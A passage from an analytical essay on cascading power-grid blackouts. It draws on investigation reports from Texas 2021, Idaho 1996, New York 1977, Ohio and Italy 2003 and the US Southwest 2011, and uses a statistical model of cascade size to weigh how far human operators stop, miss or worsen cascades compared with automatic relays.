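Heavily loaded systems can fail more abruptly. Dobson and colleagues built their loading-dependent model from 1,000 identical components, each of which passes a fixed extra load to all the others when it fails. When the average starting load was 60% of the failure limit, the distribution of failure sizes had a nearly exponential tail. At 80%, the critical load, part of the distribution followed a power law. At 90%, all 1,000 components failed in 80% of cases, none failed in 14%, and intermediate sizes never occurred. If operators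 had been keeping such a system at 80% load and then stopped, a power law fitted to past events would give the wrong shape for the distribution of future ones. However, the model doesn't represent time, so it can't show whether operators would have had time to reduce the load during a cascade.

### Where constant rates fail

The worked example assumes that the stopping and growth rates stay constant as a cascade grows, but they can change. If the stopping rate *m*(*s*) and the growth rate *g*(*s*) depend on the cascade's current size *s*, the local tail exponent at that size is *m*(*s*)/*g*(*s*). Where the growth rate rises and the stopping rate does not keep pace, the tail flattens and large events become more common than we would predict from the smaller ones.

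Forest fires give reason for caution about assuming a constant ratio of extinguishment to growth. Reed and McKelvey, in *Power-law behaviour and parametric models for the size-distribution of forest fires*, applied this kind of model to fire records from six regions of North America. A constant ratio would have produced a simple power law, but the ratio did not appear to be constant in their data. A four-parameter model with competing hazards fitted best overall.

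Power lines show a similar departure. In *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric in utility line outage data*, Dobson (2018) studied 10,942 automatic line outages recorded over 14 years by one North American utility. He treated a gap of more than an hour as the start of a new cascade, which gave 6,687 cascades, and grouped outages less than a minute apart into generations. The chance that a cascade had exactly *k* generations was close to proportional to *k*^(−3), a Zipf distribution, whereas it would fall off exponentially if the chance of stopping were the same at every generation. The fitted curve implies that 83% of cascades stop at the first generation, compared with 62% of those that reach the second and 18% of those that reach the tenth.

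The chance of stopping may appear to fall as a cascade continues simply because the cascades that last longest started in worse conditions. Dobson checked some of the obvious conditions, including storms. The exponent was 2.2 in storms and 3.1 without them, and the share of cascades that reached ten generations was 3.7% in storms and 0.4% without them. But the Zipf pattern fitted each group separately, so storms alone do not explain the falling chance of stopping. The data do not show what stopped each cascade, and the figures for later generations are based on few examples.

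People have almost no chance to act on the shortest timescale, yet most failures still go no further. Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu (2024), in *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale*, grouped connected lines that went out within the same minute in the Pacific Northwest and in New York. In both systems, 93% of these groups contained a single line, so the automatic stopping rate can be high at speeds where the human rate is zero. The fitted Zipf exponent was 4.09, which means that doubling the number of lines made a group about 17 times rarer. For whole cascades, *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* found an exponent of 2.56, so doubling the size makes a cascade only about 6 times rarer. This is not a comparison of relays with people, because a whole cascade can contain many one-minute groups.

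The division between slow and fast phases changes the worked example the most. Suppose people can stop cascades only until they reach 300 MW, when the fast phase starts. Without people, 19% of cascades get that far, compared with 5% when people are present. Above 300 MW, the same relays and physics govern every cascade, so the exponent is the same in both cases. Losing the operators makes blackouts above 3,000 MW 3.8 times as common instead of 14 times, and the same factor applies at every larger size. If early stopping is confined to the slow phase, anyone who studies only the upper tail will therefore fit the right exponent but underestimate the frequency without operators, as with thinning.

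Cascades need not all change from slow to fast at the same size. PDHonline, a provider of engineering courses, puts the last moment at which anyone could have averted the 2003 cascade of line trips at 16:05:57, but the moment that matters for the tail is when a cascade has already become large. If some slow phases last until losses reach thousands of megawatts, people who act late in those phases also affect the exponent, and the correction at 3,000 MW moves back toward 14.

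## Grid collapses that operators stopped

Official investigations support the first premise, that operators have stopped some events from growing. The most detailed is *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by NERC and the US federal energy regulator, FERC. It describes a late intervention in a very large event, in which operators were still racing to prevent a collapse after disconnecting thousands of megawatts.

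### Texas, 15 February 2021

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid that can import at most 1,220 MW from its neighbors. Severe cold pushed demand to a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February. At about 10 p.m., power stations began to fail faster, mostly because equipment froze, and the grid lost roughly another 6,000 MW of generation in three hours.

Shortly after midnight, before disconnecting anyone against their will, the operators called on customers who had agreed in advance to cut their demand. Another round of calls at 1:11 a.m. returned frequency to its normal range of 59.95 to 60.05 cycles per second (Hz) within five minutes. But generators kept failing, and reserves were so low that the loss of one small unit, producing 133 MW, pulled frequency down again at 1:18. Two minutes later, the operators gave the first of five orders for manual load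 shedding.

| Time (a.m.) | Event | Frequency (Hz) | Total shedding ordered (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | First order, 1,000 MW | 59.944 | 1,000 |
| 1:26 | Frequency recovers | 60.001 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 | Second order, 1,000 MW, after more generators fail | 59.820 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 | Third order, 3,000 MW | 59.496 | 5,000 |
| 1:51 | Timers start on generator relays | below 59.4 | 5,000 |
| 1:54 | Lowest point | 59.304 | 5,000 |
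| 1:55 | Fourth order, 3,500 MW | 59.306 | 8,500 |
| 1:55 | Frequency climbs out of the timers' range | 59.401 | 8,500 |
| 2:00 | Fifth order, 2,000 MW | rising | 10,500 |
| 2:02 | Frequency passes its target | above 60 | 10,500 |

The timers belonged to relays that disconnect generators after nine minutes below 59.4 Hz to protect them from damage. Frequency stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, about 17,000 MW of generation would have tripped, more than a quarter of what was still running. FERC and NERC say this could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. Demand at 1:50 was 61,469 MW, so a total collapse would have been about as large as the 2003 blackout.

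The operators had less time than the timers allowed, because their orders did not take effect at once. ERCOT divides each order among local transmission companies, which can switch most circuits remotely but sometimes have to send out a crew. When frequency passed 60 Hz at 2:02, the last 5,500 MW of cuts were still taking effect. By 2:30 the operators had ordered the companies to reconnect 1,500 MW.

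Most of the generators that failed that night failed because of the cold, not because other generators had failed, so most of the losses were not yet a cascade. The exceptions were 13 generator outages, totalling 3,959 MW, caused by low or fast-changing frequency. The operators prevented a much larger cascade, in which the timers would have disconnected another 17,000 MW.

### Whether automatic load shedding would have been enough

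Texas also had underfrequency relays, set to cut 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz, another 10% at 58.9 Hz and a final 10% at 58.5 Hz. The lowest frequency was just above the first setting, close enough to trip about 276 MW of demand. For those four minutes, frequency was low enough to run the generators' timers but too high for the relays to shed a full block of customers. Grid engineers normally set the load relays to act before the generator relays, and FERC and NERC recommended closing this gap.

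If the operators had given no orders after 1:50 and frequency had stayed in the gap, the timers would have disconnected 17,000 MW of generation, while all three blocks of automatic load shedding together would have removed only about 15,000 MW of demand. Demand falls a little as frequency drops, which would have made up some of the difference, but a total blackout would still have been a serious possibility.

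It is less clear what would have happened if operators had shed no load. Frequency would have fallen faster, and the first automatic block, about 3,000 MW, would have tripped earlier. That might have lifted frequency back above 59.4 Hz before the timers ran out. The operators' early orders may even have helped to hold frequency between 59.4 Hz and the level that trips the first block. By 2 a.m. they had ordered 10,500 MW of cuts, which was within the total the relays could have shed.

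However, FERC and NERC warn that a sudden automatic cut in demand could have raised voltage or frequency too far, tripping more generators. Something similar happened on a small scale at 1:55, when the rapid recovery in frequency upset the controls of a 933 MW coal unit and tripped it. FERC and NERC add that only a detailed dynamic simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread. The Texas case is therefore strong evidence that operators stopped a collapse that the relays, as set, might well not have stopped, but weaker evidence that better-set relays would also have failed.

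### What the intervention cost

The emergency continued after frequency recovered. By 7 p.m. on 15 February operators had disconnected 20,000 MW of demand, and they kept ordering cuts for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. Storm damage caused some of these outages. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected to the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The Texas cuts and smaller ones in neighboring regions together made up the largest controlled load shedding in US history. They were also the third-largest outage of any kind by megawatts lost, after those of August 2003 and August 1996.

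A successful intervention can therefore appear among the largest outages on record. Operators stopped this collapse early, after a loss of about 20,000 MW, when the uncontrolled loss might have exceeded 60,000 MW. The outage was still far enough into the tail of the distribution to affect the fitted exponent.

The cuts also reduced the supply of gas to power stations. Most of the gas production and processing sites that investigators surveyed were not on the lists of customers to protect, so some lost power when companies disconnected their circuits. FERC and NERC concluded that manual load shedding contributed to the fall in gas production, but they could not determine how much, because storm damage was cutting power to gas sites at the same time.

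Manual shedding also used up part of the automatic backup. According to FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations*, an earlier staff presentation, the manual cuts on 15 and 16 February ranged from 14% to 28% of peak demand. Companies had to spare hospitals and other critical customers, so they ran short of ordinary circuits and began to disconnect those reserved for the underfrequency relays. Because a relay cannot shed a circuit that is already off, the automatic system would have had less demand left to cut if frequency had plunged again.

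The stopped-growth model treats human and automatic stopping as independent. In Texas both depended on the same circuits, so heavy use of one weakened the other.

### Idaho, 2 and 3 July 1996

Estimates of what would have happened in Texas if operators had not acted are calculated from relay settings. The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from the western United States in 1996, when the same fault occurred on two consecutive days and operators shed load only on the second.

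The Western Systems Coordinating Council, which then coordinated the western grid, reconstructed the first day in a report that the Bonneville Power Administration (2023) later released. At 2:24 p.m. on 2 July, a 345,000-volt line from the Jim Bridger power station in Wyoming to Idaho short-circuited through a tree. Relays disconnected it in a twentieth of a second. A relay on a parallel line responded as if the fault were on that line and disconnected it too. An automatic scheme then shut down two of the station's four units, about 1,000 MW, to avoid overloading the remaining lines.

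The scheme worked as designed, and the grid should have survived. Voltages in Idaho and southern Oregon sagged but did not yet suggest a collapse. The rest took about 28 seconds:

- About 2 seconds after the units shut down, a malfunctioning relay disconnected a line in Oregon.
- After another 21 seconds, low voltage and high current tripped a line between Montana and Idaho, and voltage around Boise began to fall rapidly.
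- About 3 seconds later, relays disconnected four lines between Boise and a substation in western Idaho.
- About 2 seconds after that, relays cut the three-line link between Oregon and California, which had been carrying more than 4,000 MW.

The western grid split into five islands, and underfrequency relays cut demand in those short of generation. More than 2 million customers lost power, about 10% of the total, and most had it back within half an hour.

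The fault recurred at 2:03 p.m. on 3 July. This time operators shed load by hand, which reduced the current on the lines still supplying Idaho and so supported the voltage. The western grid did not break up. *Review of Recent Reliability Issues and System Events* (Hauer and Dagle, 1999) lists the day as a "near miss".

They also report that the breakup of 2 July followed almost exactly the same path as one in December 1994. In the earlier breakup, a dirty insulator caused a fault on a line carrying power from Jim Bridger, and a relay wrongly tripped a parallel circuit. More lines tripped 9, 41 and 52 seconds after the first fault, and within a few more seconds the western grid had split into four islands. Much the same sequence therefore began three times in 19 months. It led to a breakup twice and to a near miss once, when operators shed load in time.

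The blackout of 2 July is the best available estimate of what the operators prevented on 3 July. It cut power to about 2 million customers, and automatic islanding and load shedding kept it from taking down the entire western grid. By that estimate, the operators kept an event out of the record that was far larger than the 140,000 customers at which Nesti and colleagues' fitted tail begins.

The two days had the same trigger but are only partly comparable. Demand and power flows change from day to day. On 2 July a malfunctioning relay also removed the Oregon line within seconds, and if that line stayed in service the next day, the operators had an easier problem. They also knew from the previous afternoon where the sequence could lead, whereas on 2 July they would have had only about 23 seconds to recognise an unfamiliar problem before voltage around Boise began to collapse. The case shows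 that operators can stop a cascade they have just seen, but it is weaker evidence that they could stop a new one.

Engineers could also have applied the same lesson with a relay, although timing would have been difficult. On 2 July, voltage fell steeply for only about 5 seconds before the link to California failed. Undervoltage relays usually wait more than 3 seconds before acting, so one would have needed to respond to the milder sag that came first.

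### Overloads in the central United States

During the 2021 storm, operators also shed load in two regions next to Texas, run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP). Both belong to the much larger Eastern Interconnection, whose frequency stayed normal on the morning of 15 February even while the two regions were losing generators, so underfrequency relays had nothing to respond to. The danger came from lines overloaded by the very large amounts of power the two regions were importing from the east.

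At 6:00 a.m. on 16 February, MISO declared an emergency because the loss of one 345,000-volt line could have caused a cascade. Its operators ordered load shedding in western Louisiana at 6:05, the line failed at 6:10, and they ordered more at 6:26, for a total of 1,000 MW. Soon afterwards they cut SPP's imports through MISO by about 4,300 MW. SPP was already short of generation, and its operators disconnected 2,718 MW of demand in two steps. Both regions had reconnected the affected customers by about 10:10 a.m.

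MISO's operators protected their own lines partly by passing the shortage on to a neighbor, which then disconnected more customers than they had.

That evening, more generators failed in MISO's southern region, and the flow of power into it from the north exceeded the agreed limit of 3,000 MW. MISO asked neighboring operators to raise the limit to 3,700 MW, but they refused because they found that this would overload other lines. At 6:40 p.m. MISO ordered 700 MW of load shedding, which according to FERC and NERC was meant to avoid widespread cascading outages. By 7:00 the flow was back under the limit.

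Such claims are harder to check than the one about Idaho. The limits are forecasts of what the grid could survive, so operators who follow them will sometimes disconnect customers to prepare for a failure that never comes, and those cuts also look like prevented collapses. The morning case is more convincing because the line MISO was worried about did fail. If the operators had left the overloads alone, line relays would probably have acted first. Underfrequency relays would have helped only if part of the grid had separated and run short of generation.

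People had time to act in all these cases, but they do not always. WECC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance Report* describes how part of the western grid separated and collapsed within 6 seconds despite automatic load shedding, before operators could do anything.

### Why records contain so few saves

Investigators usually study events that did serious damage. The operators' success on 3 July 1996 attracted attention partly because it came a day after a major blackout. Most successful interventions do not happen so close to a major blackout, and many do not cut power to any customers.

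The 2021 emergency included several of these. At 1:16 a.m. on 15 February, ERCOT's frequency was back to normal after voluntary reductions in demand. If generators had stopped failing then, there would have been no operator-ordered blackout to record. A few hours later, MISO was close to cutting SPP's imports because MISO's lines were congested. PJM, the grid operator to the east, took some wind generation offline to relieve the congestion, which let MISO delay the cut until 7:30 a.m. MISO's operators also changed the output of a nuclear unit to relieve an overloaded 500,000-volt line. These actions are on record because investigators were reconstructing the larger disaster.

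Even detailed investigations can miss some switching operations. Hauer and Dagle say that a disturbance and the restoration afterwards can involve several hundred, a few of which may never be recorded. Near-collapses are also hard to find in generator statistics. NERC's database of generator outages had no code for outages caused by abnormal frequency, so companies reported them under other causes. FERC and NERC identified the 13 such outages in Texas only by collecting written descriptions from the companies.

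The available counts are small. NERC's *System Disturbances 1998* (2024) covers five disturbances, one of which involved line losses and manual load shedding in Colorado. Two of the eleven disturbances that Hauer and Dagle review have "near miss" in their titles. FERC and NERC count four cold-weather emergencies from 2011 to 2021 that threatened the grid, and operators had to shed firm load in three of them.

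Manual load shedding is therefore a regular part of serious emergencies. But these figures are not enough to estimate the human stopping rate in the worked example. A researcher would also need to count the incidents that operators ended without disconnecting customers and those they tried and failed to stop, and to exclude cuts that only shared out a shortage and would have made no difference to a cascade.

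## Blackouts that operators failed to stop or made larger

In several of the largest blackouts on record, operators had time to act but did not use it, or used it badly. These cases are the main evidence against the first premise. In the four described below, operators had between 11 minutes and about an hour after the first serious trouble before failures came too fast for them to respond.

### New York, 13 July 1977

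Consolidated Edison (Con Edison), the utility for New York City and most of Westchester County, imported part of its power from neighboring utilities. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *The Con Edison Power Failure of July 13 and 14, 1977* (1978), lightning struck two of the company's main transmission lines at 8:37 p.m. A badly designed relay circuit then opened a third line, and a nuclear unit shut down because no line was left to carry its output. Con Edison lost 1,310 MW of supply, but the neighboring utilities replaced nearly all of it and the grid stayed stable.

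The operator on duty waited 8 minutes before asking the city's power stations for more output. He got less than he expected, partly because crews were inspecting some of the gas turbines and nobody had told him.

A second strike at 8:56 cut off a link that had been bringing in 1,044 MW from the northwest, and a relay with a bent contact wrongly disconnected another line. One of the remaining lines from the north now carried 1,356 MW, above its short-time emergency rating of 1,016 MW. Company procedure required operators to relieve such an overload within 5 minutes, but this one lasted 23.

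| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:37 | First lightning strike |
| 8:56 | Second strike leaves the remaining links heavily overloaded |
| 8:57 | The state's senior dispatcher tells Con Edison's operator to shed load |
| 8:59 | The dispatcher asks for about 400 MW, and repeats the request at 9:02 |
| 9:08 | The operator learns that the northwestern link is open |
| 9:19 | A line on the northern route fails, probably after sagging into a tree |
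| 9:20 | The operator's supervisor orders load shedding |
| 9:22 | Long Island's operator disconnects a link that was supplying 520 MW |
| 9:24 | Con Edison's operator tries to shed load, without effect |
| 9:29 | The link to New Jersey fails, and the last remaining link trips at once |
| 9:36 | The whole system is down |

The dispatcher worked for the New York Power Pool, which coordinated the state's utilities. He could see the overloads but could not disconnect Con Edison's customers himself. On the recorded calls he urged the operator to press the button, saying "shed it and then you worry about it afterwards", and the operator answered that he was trying.

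The operator apparently thought the northwestern link was closed but carrying no power, while the dispatcher knew it was open and assumed the operator knew too. Con Edison's control room had no direct display of which lines were in service, so the operator had to infer this from the power flows. Once he knew the link was open, he spent most of the next 11 minutes on the phone to his supervisor, who was at home without the data. Other control rooms were trying to reach the operator during that time.

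He proposed opening the overloaded northern line to relieve it, which would have pushed its load onto the other lines. The dispatcher and the supervisor talked him out of it. He then lowered the voltage by 5%, which could cover only about 150 MW of a 1,200 MW shortfall. When he finally tried to disconnect customers, he seems to have turned the master switch to the wrong position, so the buttons did nothing.

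Investigators thought the operator plainly needed to cut at least 500 MW, about 8% of demand, as soon as he knew the link was open. Instead the company lost all of its load, nearly 6,000 MW, and more than 8 million people were without power for 5 to 25 hours. The last chance to shed load by hand came before 9:29. Relays then disconnected about 2,230 MW, well over the 1,700 MW shortfall, but the sudden cut pushed voltage too high on the city's underground cables. A large generator tripped, and the other generators followed. A smaller cut half an hour earlier would probably have helped more.

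The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission called the operator's failure to act the "single most important cause" of the blackout. An earlier federal study, *Staff report on July 13-14, 1977, electric system disturbance*, put less weight on him and concluded that the design of the network and its protective devices was inadequate. The final report acknowledged that the lightning and faulty relays had removed more equipment than planners expect a grid to withstand losing without shedding load. These losses created an emergency that only load shedding or a quick increase in the city's own generation could end, and a person had to order either one.

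### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The August 2003 blackout began in the area served by FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the company's alarm software stopped working at 2:14 p.m. The screens still showed data, but no new alarms appeared, and for more than an hour the operators did not realise that the alarms had failed.

MISO, the regional coordinator that should have caught what FirstEnergy missed, had a different software problem. Its state estimator, a program that combines scattered measurements into one consistent model of the grid, produced a bad result just after noon. An analyst switched off its automatic runs to fix the fault and forgot to switch them back on. Missing information about another line then spoiled later results, and the tool was not fully working again until 4:04 p.m.

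Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of the main lines into the Cleveland and Akron area touched trees and failed. None was carrying more than its rated load, and the first was carrying only 44% of it. The failures overloaded smaller lines in the area, which began to fail as well.

Staff at AEP, a neighboring utility, called FirstEnergy's operators at 2:32 about a line that had tripped and reconnected. The operators had seen no alarm for it and treated the report as a problem with someone else's equipment. Later calls brought more warnings, but the operators kept trusting their own screens, which showed no alarms. They, MISO and the neighboring utilities did not begin to see that the local grid was in danger until around 3:46.

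The Task Force concluded that by then the only remedy left was to disconnect at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron. Nobody tried to do this, and the final blackout reached 61,800 MW, about 41 times that minimum.

It is less certain how late operators could still have prevented the blackout. The Task Force wrote that shedding 1,500 MW of load before a critical line failed at 4:05:57 p.m. could have averted it, but also that even a large cut may already have been too late by 3:46. Even if 3:46 was too late, operators had about 40 minutes to act after the first of the three lines failed, though they would have needed to know that it had failed.

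### Italy, 28 September 2003

Six weeks later, at 3:01 a.m., electricity arced from the Lukmanier line in Switzerland to a tree while Italy was importing heavily from the north. The line was loaded to 86% of its capacity, according to a Hong Kong government summary. Operators tried to switch it back on and failed because the voltages at its two ends were too far out of phase. Much of its power had moved to a second Swiss line, the San Bernardino, which could carry the extra load for only about 15 minutes.

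The San Bernardino line failed at 3:25 a.m. The other lines into Italy tripped within seconds, and the Italian grid collapsed about two and a half minutes later. Operators began restoring supply at 3:42 and finished at about 11 p.m.

Governments disputed who had wasted the 24 minutes. UCTE, then the association of grid operators in continental Europe, partly blamed the Swiss. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems (2004), UCTE identified the two primary causes as the failure to reconnect the first line and the slow reaction of Swiss operators afterwards. The Swiss Federal Office of Energy (SFOE) replied that these were only the trigger. It said that ETRANS, the Swiss coordinator, had immediately asked the Italian operator to cut about 300 MW of excess imports, and that the Italians had responded too slowly.

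The timeline in UCTE's *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) shows that both ETRANS and the Italian operator contributed to the delay. ETRANS called at 3:11, ten minutes after the first failure, and the Italian operator had made the requested cut by 3:21. The second line still failed four minutes later. "Immediately" is therefore hard to defend, but a faster Italian response to the same request might not have been enough, because the 300 MW cut did not remove the overload.

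Operators could have cut imports much further by stopping the pumps at Italian power stations, which were using more than 3,000 MW that night to move water uphill for later generation. This would not have disconnected any households, so reluctance to black out customers can't explain the delay. UCTE described a lack of urgency about the overloaded line.

The European Union's Joint Research Centre found that this blackout and the American one both began when a trivial event, such as contact with a tree, combined with other problems. Blackouts that begin this way tend to develop slowly at first, giving people time to act, as both of these did.

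### The US Southwest, 8 September 2011

FERC and NERC's joint inquiry (2012) examined a much faster blackout. At 3:27 p.m. a technician in Arizona missed a step while switching equipment at a substation, and a 500,000-volt line that carried power toward San Diego tripped. The power shifted to weaker lines to the north and south. Two overloaded transformers in California's Imperial Valley tripped within a minute, and then more equipment tripped. Eleven minutes after the first trip, an automatic scheme cut San Diego's remaining link to the north, and the area's grid collapsed. About 2.7 million customers lost power.

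WECC's reliability coordinator had the authority to order grid operators across the region to act, but issued no directive in those 11 minutes. The line's owner gave others a reason to wait by telling them that it expected the line back shortly, although the voltages at the line's two ends were too far out of step to reconnect it.

An order might not have worked. Several of the failures came before anyone could have made sense of the first, and FERC and NERC found that the grid had not met the N-1 rule beforehand. Acting before 3:27 would probably have been more useful, because operators could then have changed generation so that losing one line would not start a cascade. Of the four cases, this one gives the least evidence about whether people waste the time they have.

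### How situational awareness fails

Psychologists, following Mica Endsley, usually divide situational awareness into noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Panteli and Kirschen applied this division to grid control rooms in *Situation awareness in power systems* (2015). The division is useful because the four control rooms failed at different stages, and a tool that fixes one kind of failure may not help with another.

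In Ohio, the operators did not notice the problem because they were relying on alarms that had stopped working. In New York, the operator saw a reading of zero on the northwestern link, which could mean the line was either idle or open, and he chose the wrong explanation. In Italy, operators knew which line was overloaded but did not act as if it would fail within minutes.

These problems were worse because FirstEnergy, ETRANS and the Southwestern utilities each knew too little about the condition of their neighbors' equipment or about what their neighbors intended to do. In 2011, some utilities had also planned the day using outdated models that did not properly represent generators and lines outside their own areas, so their studies missed how one failure would spread.

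Operators can also fail to act when they have the information they need. By 9:08 New York's operator knew that the link was open, and the dispatcher had already told him to shed load, but he still did not do it. In an appendix to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's report, the psychologist Joseph Colmen looked for reasons in how Con Edison chose and trained its staff.

Con Edison had chosen its system operators from a pool of only five power dispatchers, who mainly bought and sold electricity economically. Colmen relayed reports that the people involved may have been good at daily operations but unprepared for emergencies. System operators had to be able to move at once from routine monitoring to intense alertness, and to make decisions while expecting public blame for a mistake. Con Edison trained its operators but did not regularly test whether they could do this under stress.

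Few operators have ever faced a collapse, so they have little experience to guide them. An operator who saves the grid by disconnecting 500 MW of customers cannot prove afterwards that the cut was necessary, and an overload may clear by itself if the operator waits. These incentives to wait were probably strong in New York, where the operator passed the decision to his supervisor.

### Unreliable operators and the size of the tail

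Operators could still have limited some blackouts even if they often failed, and Premise 1 requires only that they stopped some cascades. These four cases are famous because the operators failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often operators succeed, and neither can the saves in Texas and Idaho.

In the earlier worked example of the stopped-growth model, people stop cascades at an invented rate of 0.08 per minute. Even at that fairly good rate, they would fail to stop a cascade within 11 minutes about 41% of the time, and within 24 minutes about 15% of the time. We would therefore expect a few cases like the Southwest and Italy even if operators are useful on average.

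At the same rate, operators would fail for a full hour less than 1% of the time, which makes the Ohio failure look very unlikely. The better explanation is that the rate was not constant. An operator who has the wrong picture at minute 10 usually still has it at minute 30, because the dead alarm or misread screen is still there. Each extra minute is therefore not a fresh chance to correct the mistake.

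This matters for the correction. Suppose that in one incident in five the operators are confused throughout and never act, while in the other four they stop cascades at the old rate of 0.08 per minute. If *q* is the share of incidents with confused operators, and *h*, *a* and *g* are again the human stopping rate, the other stopping rate and the growth rate, then

P(*S* > *s*) = *q*(*s*/*S*₀)^(−*a*/*g*) + (1 − *q*)(*s*/*S*₀)^(−(*h* + *a*)/*g*).

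The second term shrinks faster as *s* grows, so the very largest blackouts come almost entirely from incidents with confused operators. With *q* = 0.2 and the other numbers unchanged, removing people makes cascades above 3,000 MW about 3.9 times as common. The factor was 14 when people were equally reliable in every incident. Here it cannot exceed 1/*q* = 5, however large the blackout.

In that case, as with thinning, the upper tail already has nearly the exponent it would have without people, and the record understates only the frequency. Opponents of the claim say nearly this about the largest outages, and it is compatible with premise 1. Both sides can be right if human control is effective in most incidents and missing in a few.

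### When operators make things worse

Operators can make a cascade worse, but the model so far only allows them to stop it or do nothing. In Europe in 2006, operators joined two parts of a substation to reduce the load on a line and overloaded it instead. In Spain in 2025, steps that calmed oscillations on the grid also raised its voltage before the collapse.

A New York example is more ambiguous. At 9:22 Long Island's operator disconnected the link to Con Edison, with the approval of the state's control center, which cut off 520 MW to a company already desperately short of power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission judged this prudent on the information available, because Con Edison had not shed load as promised, its operator could not be reached, and Long Island risked blacking out too. The action made New York City's collapse more likely but may have kept the blackout from spreading.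 Whether it counts as a failure depends on whether the event is defined as the city's blackout alone or includes the neighboring systems.

Con Edison also lengthened that blackout by trying, immediately after the collapse, to re-energise large parts of the network at once without first splitting it into sections that it could supply. The attempt took more than an hour and damaged transformers and other equipment. It increased the energy not served but not the megawatts lost.

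If operators sometimes speed up cascades, they offset part of their benefit. In the worked example, operators who stopped cascades at a rate of 0.08 per minute but also made them grow 80% faster would leave the tail exponent at 0.72, exactly where it would be without them. These inquiries provide no evidence that the average harm is that large. But estimates of the effect of replacing operators should subtract the blackouts operators start or enlarge from the ones they prevent.

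### Whether operators have become better since 2003

The four cases may also be out of date. After 2003, North American regulators made reliability standards mandatory, utilities improved their alarm systems and training, and grid companies installed many more sensors that take synchronised measurements across wide areas. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (August 2004) already announced a list of accomplishments and major remaining challenges.

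If these changes helped operators stop a larger share of cascades, the older record would overstate the risk on today's grid. It would still understate the risk on a grid with no operators and nothing in their place.

The correction would then depend on whether the record predates the improvements. Suppose the human rate was 0.04 per minute before the improvements and 0.08 after. Removing people would make cascades above 3,000 MW about 3.8 times as common as in the older record, but 14 times as common as in the newer one. A researcher who applied today's human rate to the older data would overcorrect, also by a factor of 3.8.

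Some evidence suggests that operators learn from blackouts. After the July 1977 blackout, Con Edison began cutting imports during thunderstorms and added staff to its control center. On 26 September, another storm took out lines and a good deal of generation, but the system held. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission considered the two storms comparably severe and took the result as confirmation that operations, more than equipment, had been at fault in July. As in Idaho in 1996, though, the staff had a recent blackout to learn from.

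The evidence after 2003 is mixed. Texas operators shed load in time in 2021, when automatic shedding might not have been enough. But after the 2011 Southwest blackout, eight years after the Ohio one, investigators again found that operators had poor real-time awareness and a poor view of neighboring grids. The blackout counts by Hines and colleagues stop in 2006, too early to judge most of the new tools. Utilities could learn more by running the same simulated emergencies with old and new displays and timing how long operators take to shed load.

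Even a clear fall in large blackouts would not show that operators had improved, because companies often respond to a human failure by adding automatic equipment that can prevent blackouts even when operators fail. After its 1977 blackout, Con Edison proposed a scheme that would automatically disconnect some customers if its links to other utilities were overloaded and the operator had not acted.

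## Automatic protection and cascades too fast for people

Con Edison proposed an automatic device as a backup in case an operator did not act. Most large grids already have several such devices, and they are the main test of the fourth premise, that nothing else limits the size of a blackout as much as people do. People cannot influence the fast phase of a cascade, so any limit in that phase has to come from relays, the physics of the grid, or the cascade running out of grid to disable.

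### How automatic devices stop a cascade

When a grid loses generation, its spinning machines make up the shortfall from the energy stored in their rotation, and they slow down. Before anything else responds, frequency falls at a rate of

*f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2*H*) Hz per second,

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the share of supply lost and *H* is the number of seconds for which the stored energy could replace the whole supply. If *H* is 5 seconds and a 50 Hz grid loses a tenth of its supply, frequency falls by 0.5 Hz per second. It reaches 49 Hz in 2 seconds and 47.5 Hz in 5. European rules let large generators disconnect below 47.5 Hz, so after that the grid is probably lost.

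Underfrequency load shedding is the main defence. UCTE's *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* gives the settings that continental Europe used at the time:

1. Power stations with spare capacity automatically raise their output, most of it within about 15 seconds.
2. At 49.5 Hz, relays disconnect the pumps at pumped-storage plants.
3. Near 49 Hz, relays disconnect a first block of customers.
4. If frequency keeps falling, they disconnect another block at every further 0.4 or 0.5 Hz.

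Each block narrows the gap between supply and demand, so frequency falls more slowly and eventually stops falling.

Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage is local, so undervoltage relays protect one district at a time. For example, a scheme might cut 5% of a district's demand once voltage had stayed 10% below normal for 3.5 seconds, then cut more after 5 seconds and again after 8. The delay gives other relays time to clear an ordinary short circuit, which also pulls voltage down.

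Relays can also split the grid. If the generators in two regions fall out of step, large swings of power run along the lines between them, and relays open those lines. Each region then has to balance its own supply and demand. A region that was importing power has too little generation and sheds load, while the region that was exporting to it has too much generation.

Engineers build special automatic schemes for failures they have foreseen. These schemes respond to a specific event, such as the loss of a particular line, by disconnecting chosen generators, lines or customers. They act very quickly, but only as their designers planned. The scheme at the Jim Bridger power station worked correctly on 2 July 1996, but the western grid still broke up. In 2011, the scheme near San Diego cut the area's last link to the north.

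### How the same devices drive a cascade

Distance relays with a long reach can spread a cascade by disconnecting overloaded lines as if they had short-circuited. Generator relays can spread it too. They disconnect a generator when frequency or voltage leaves a set range, which protects the generator but removes supply from a grid already under strain. Many small generators share the same settings, so thousands can disconnect at once, whereas operators rarely make the same mistake at the same moment.

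Some relays have defects that nobody can detect in normal operation. Chen, Thorp and Dobson (2005), in *Cascading dynamics and mitigation assessment in power system disturbances*, call these hidden failures. A relay with such a defect works normally until a neighboring line trips, and then it disconnects its own line even though that line has no fault. The relay that disconnected the parallel line from Jim Bridger in July 1996 failed in this way.

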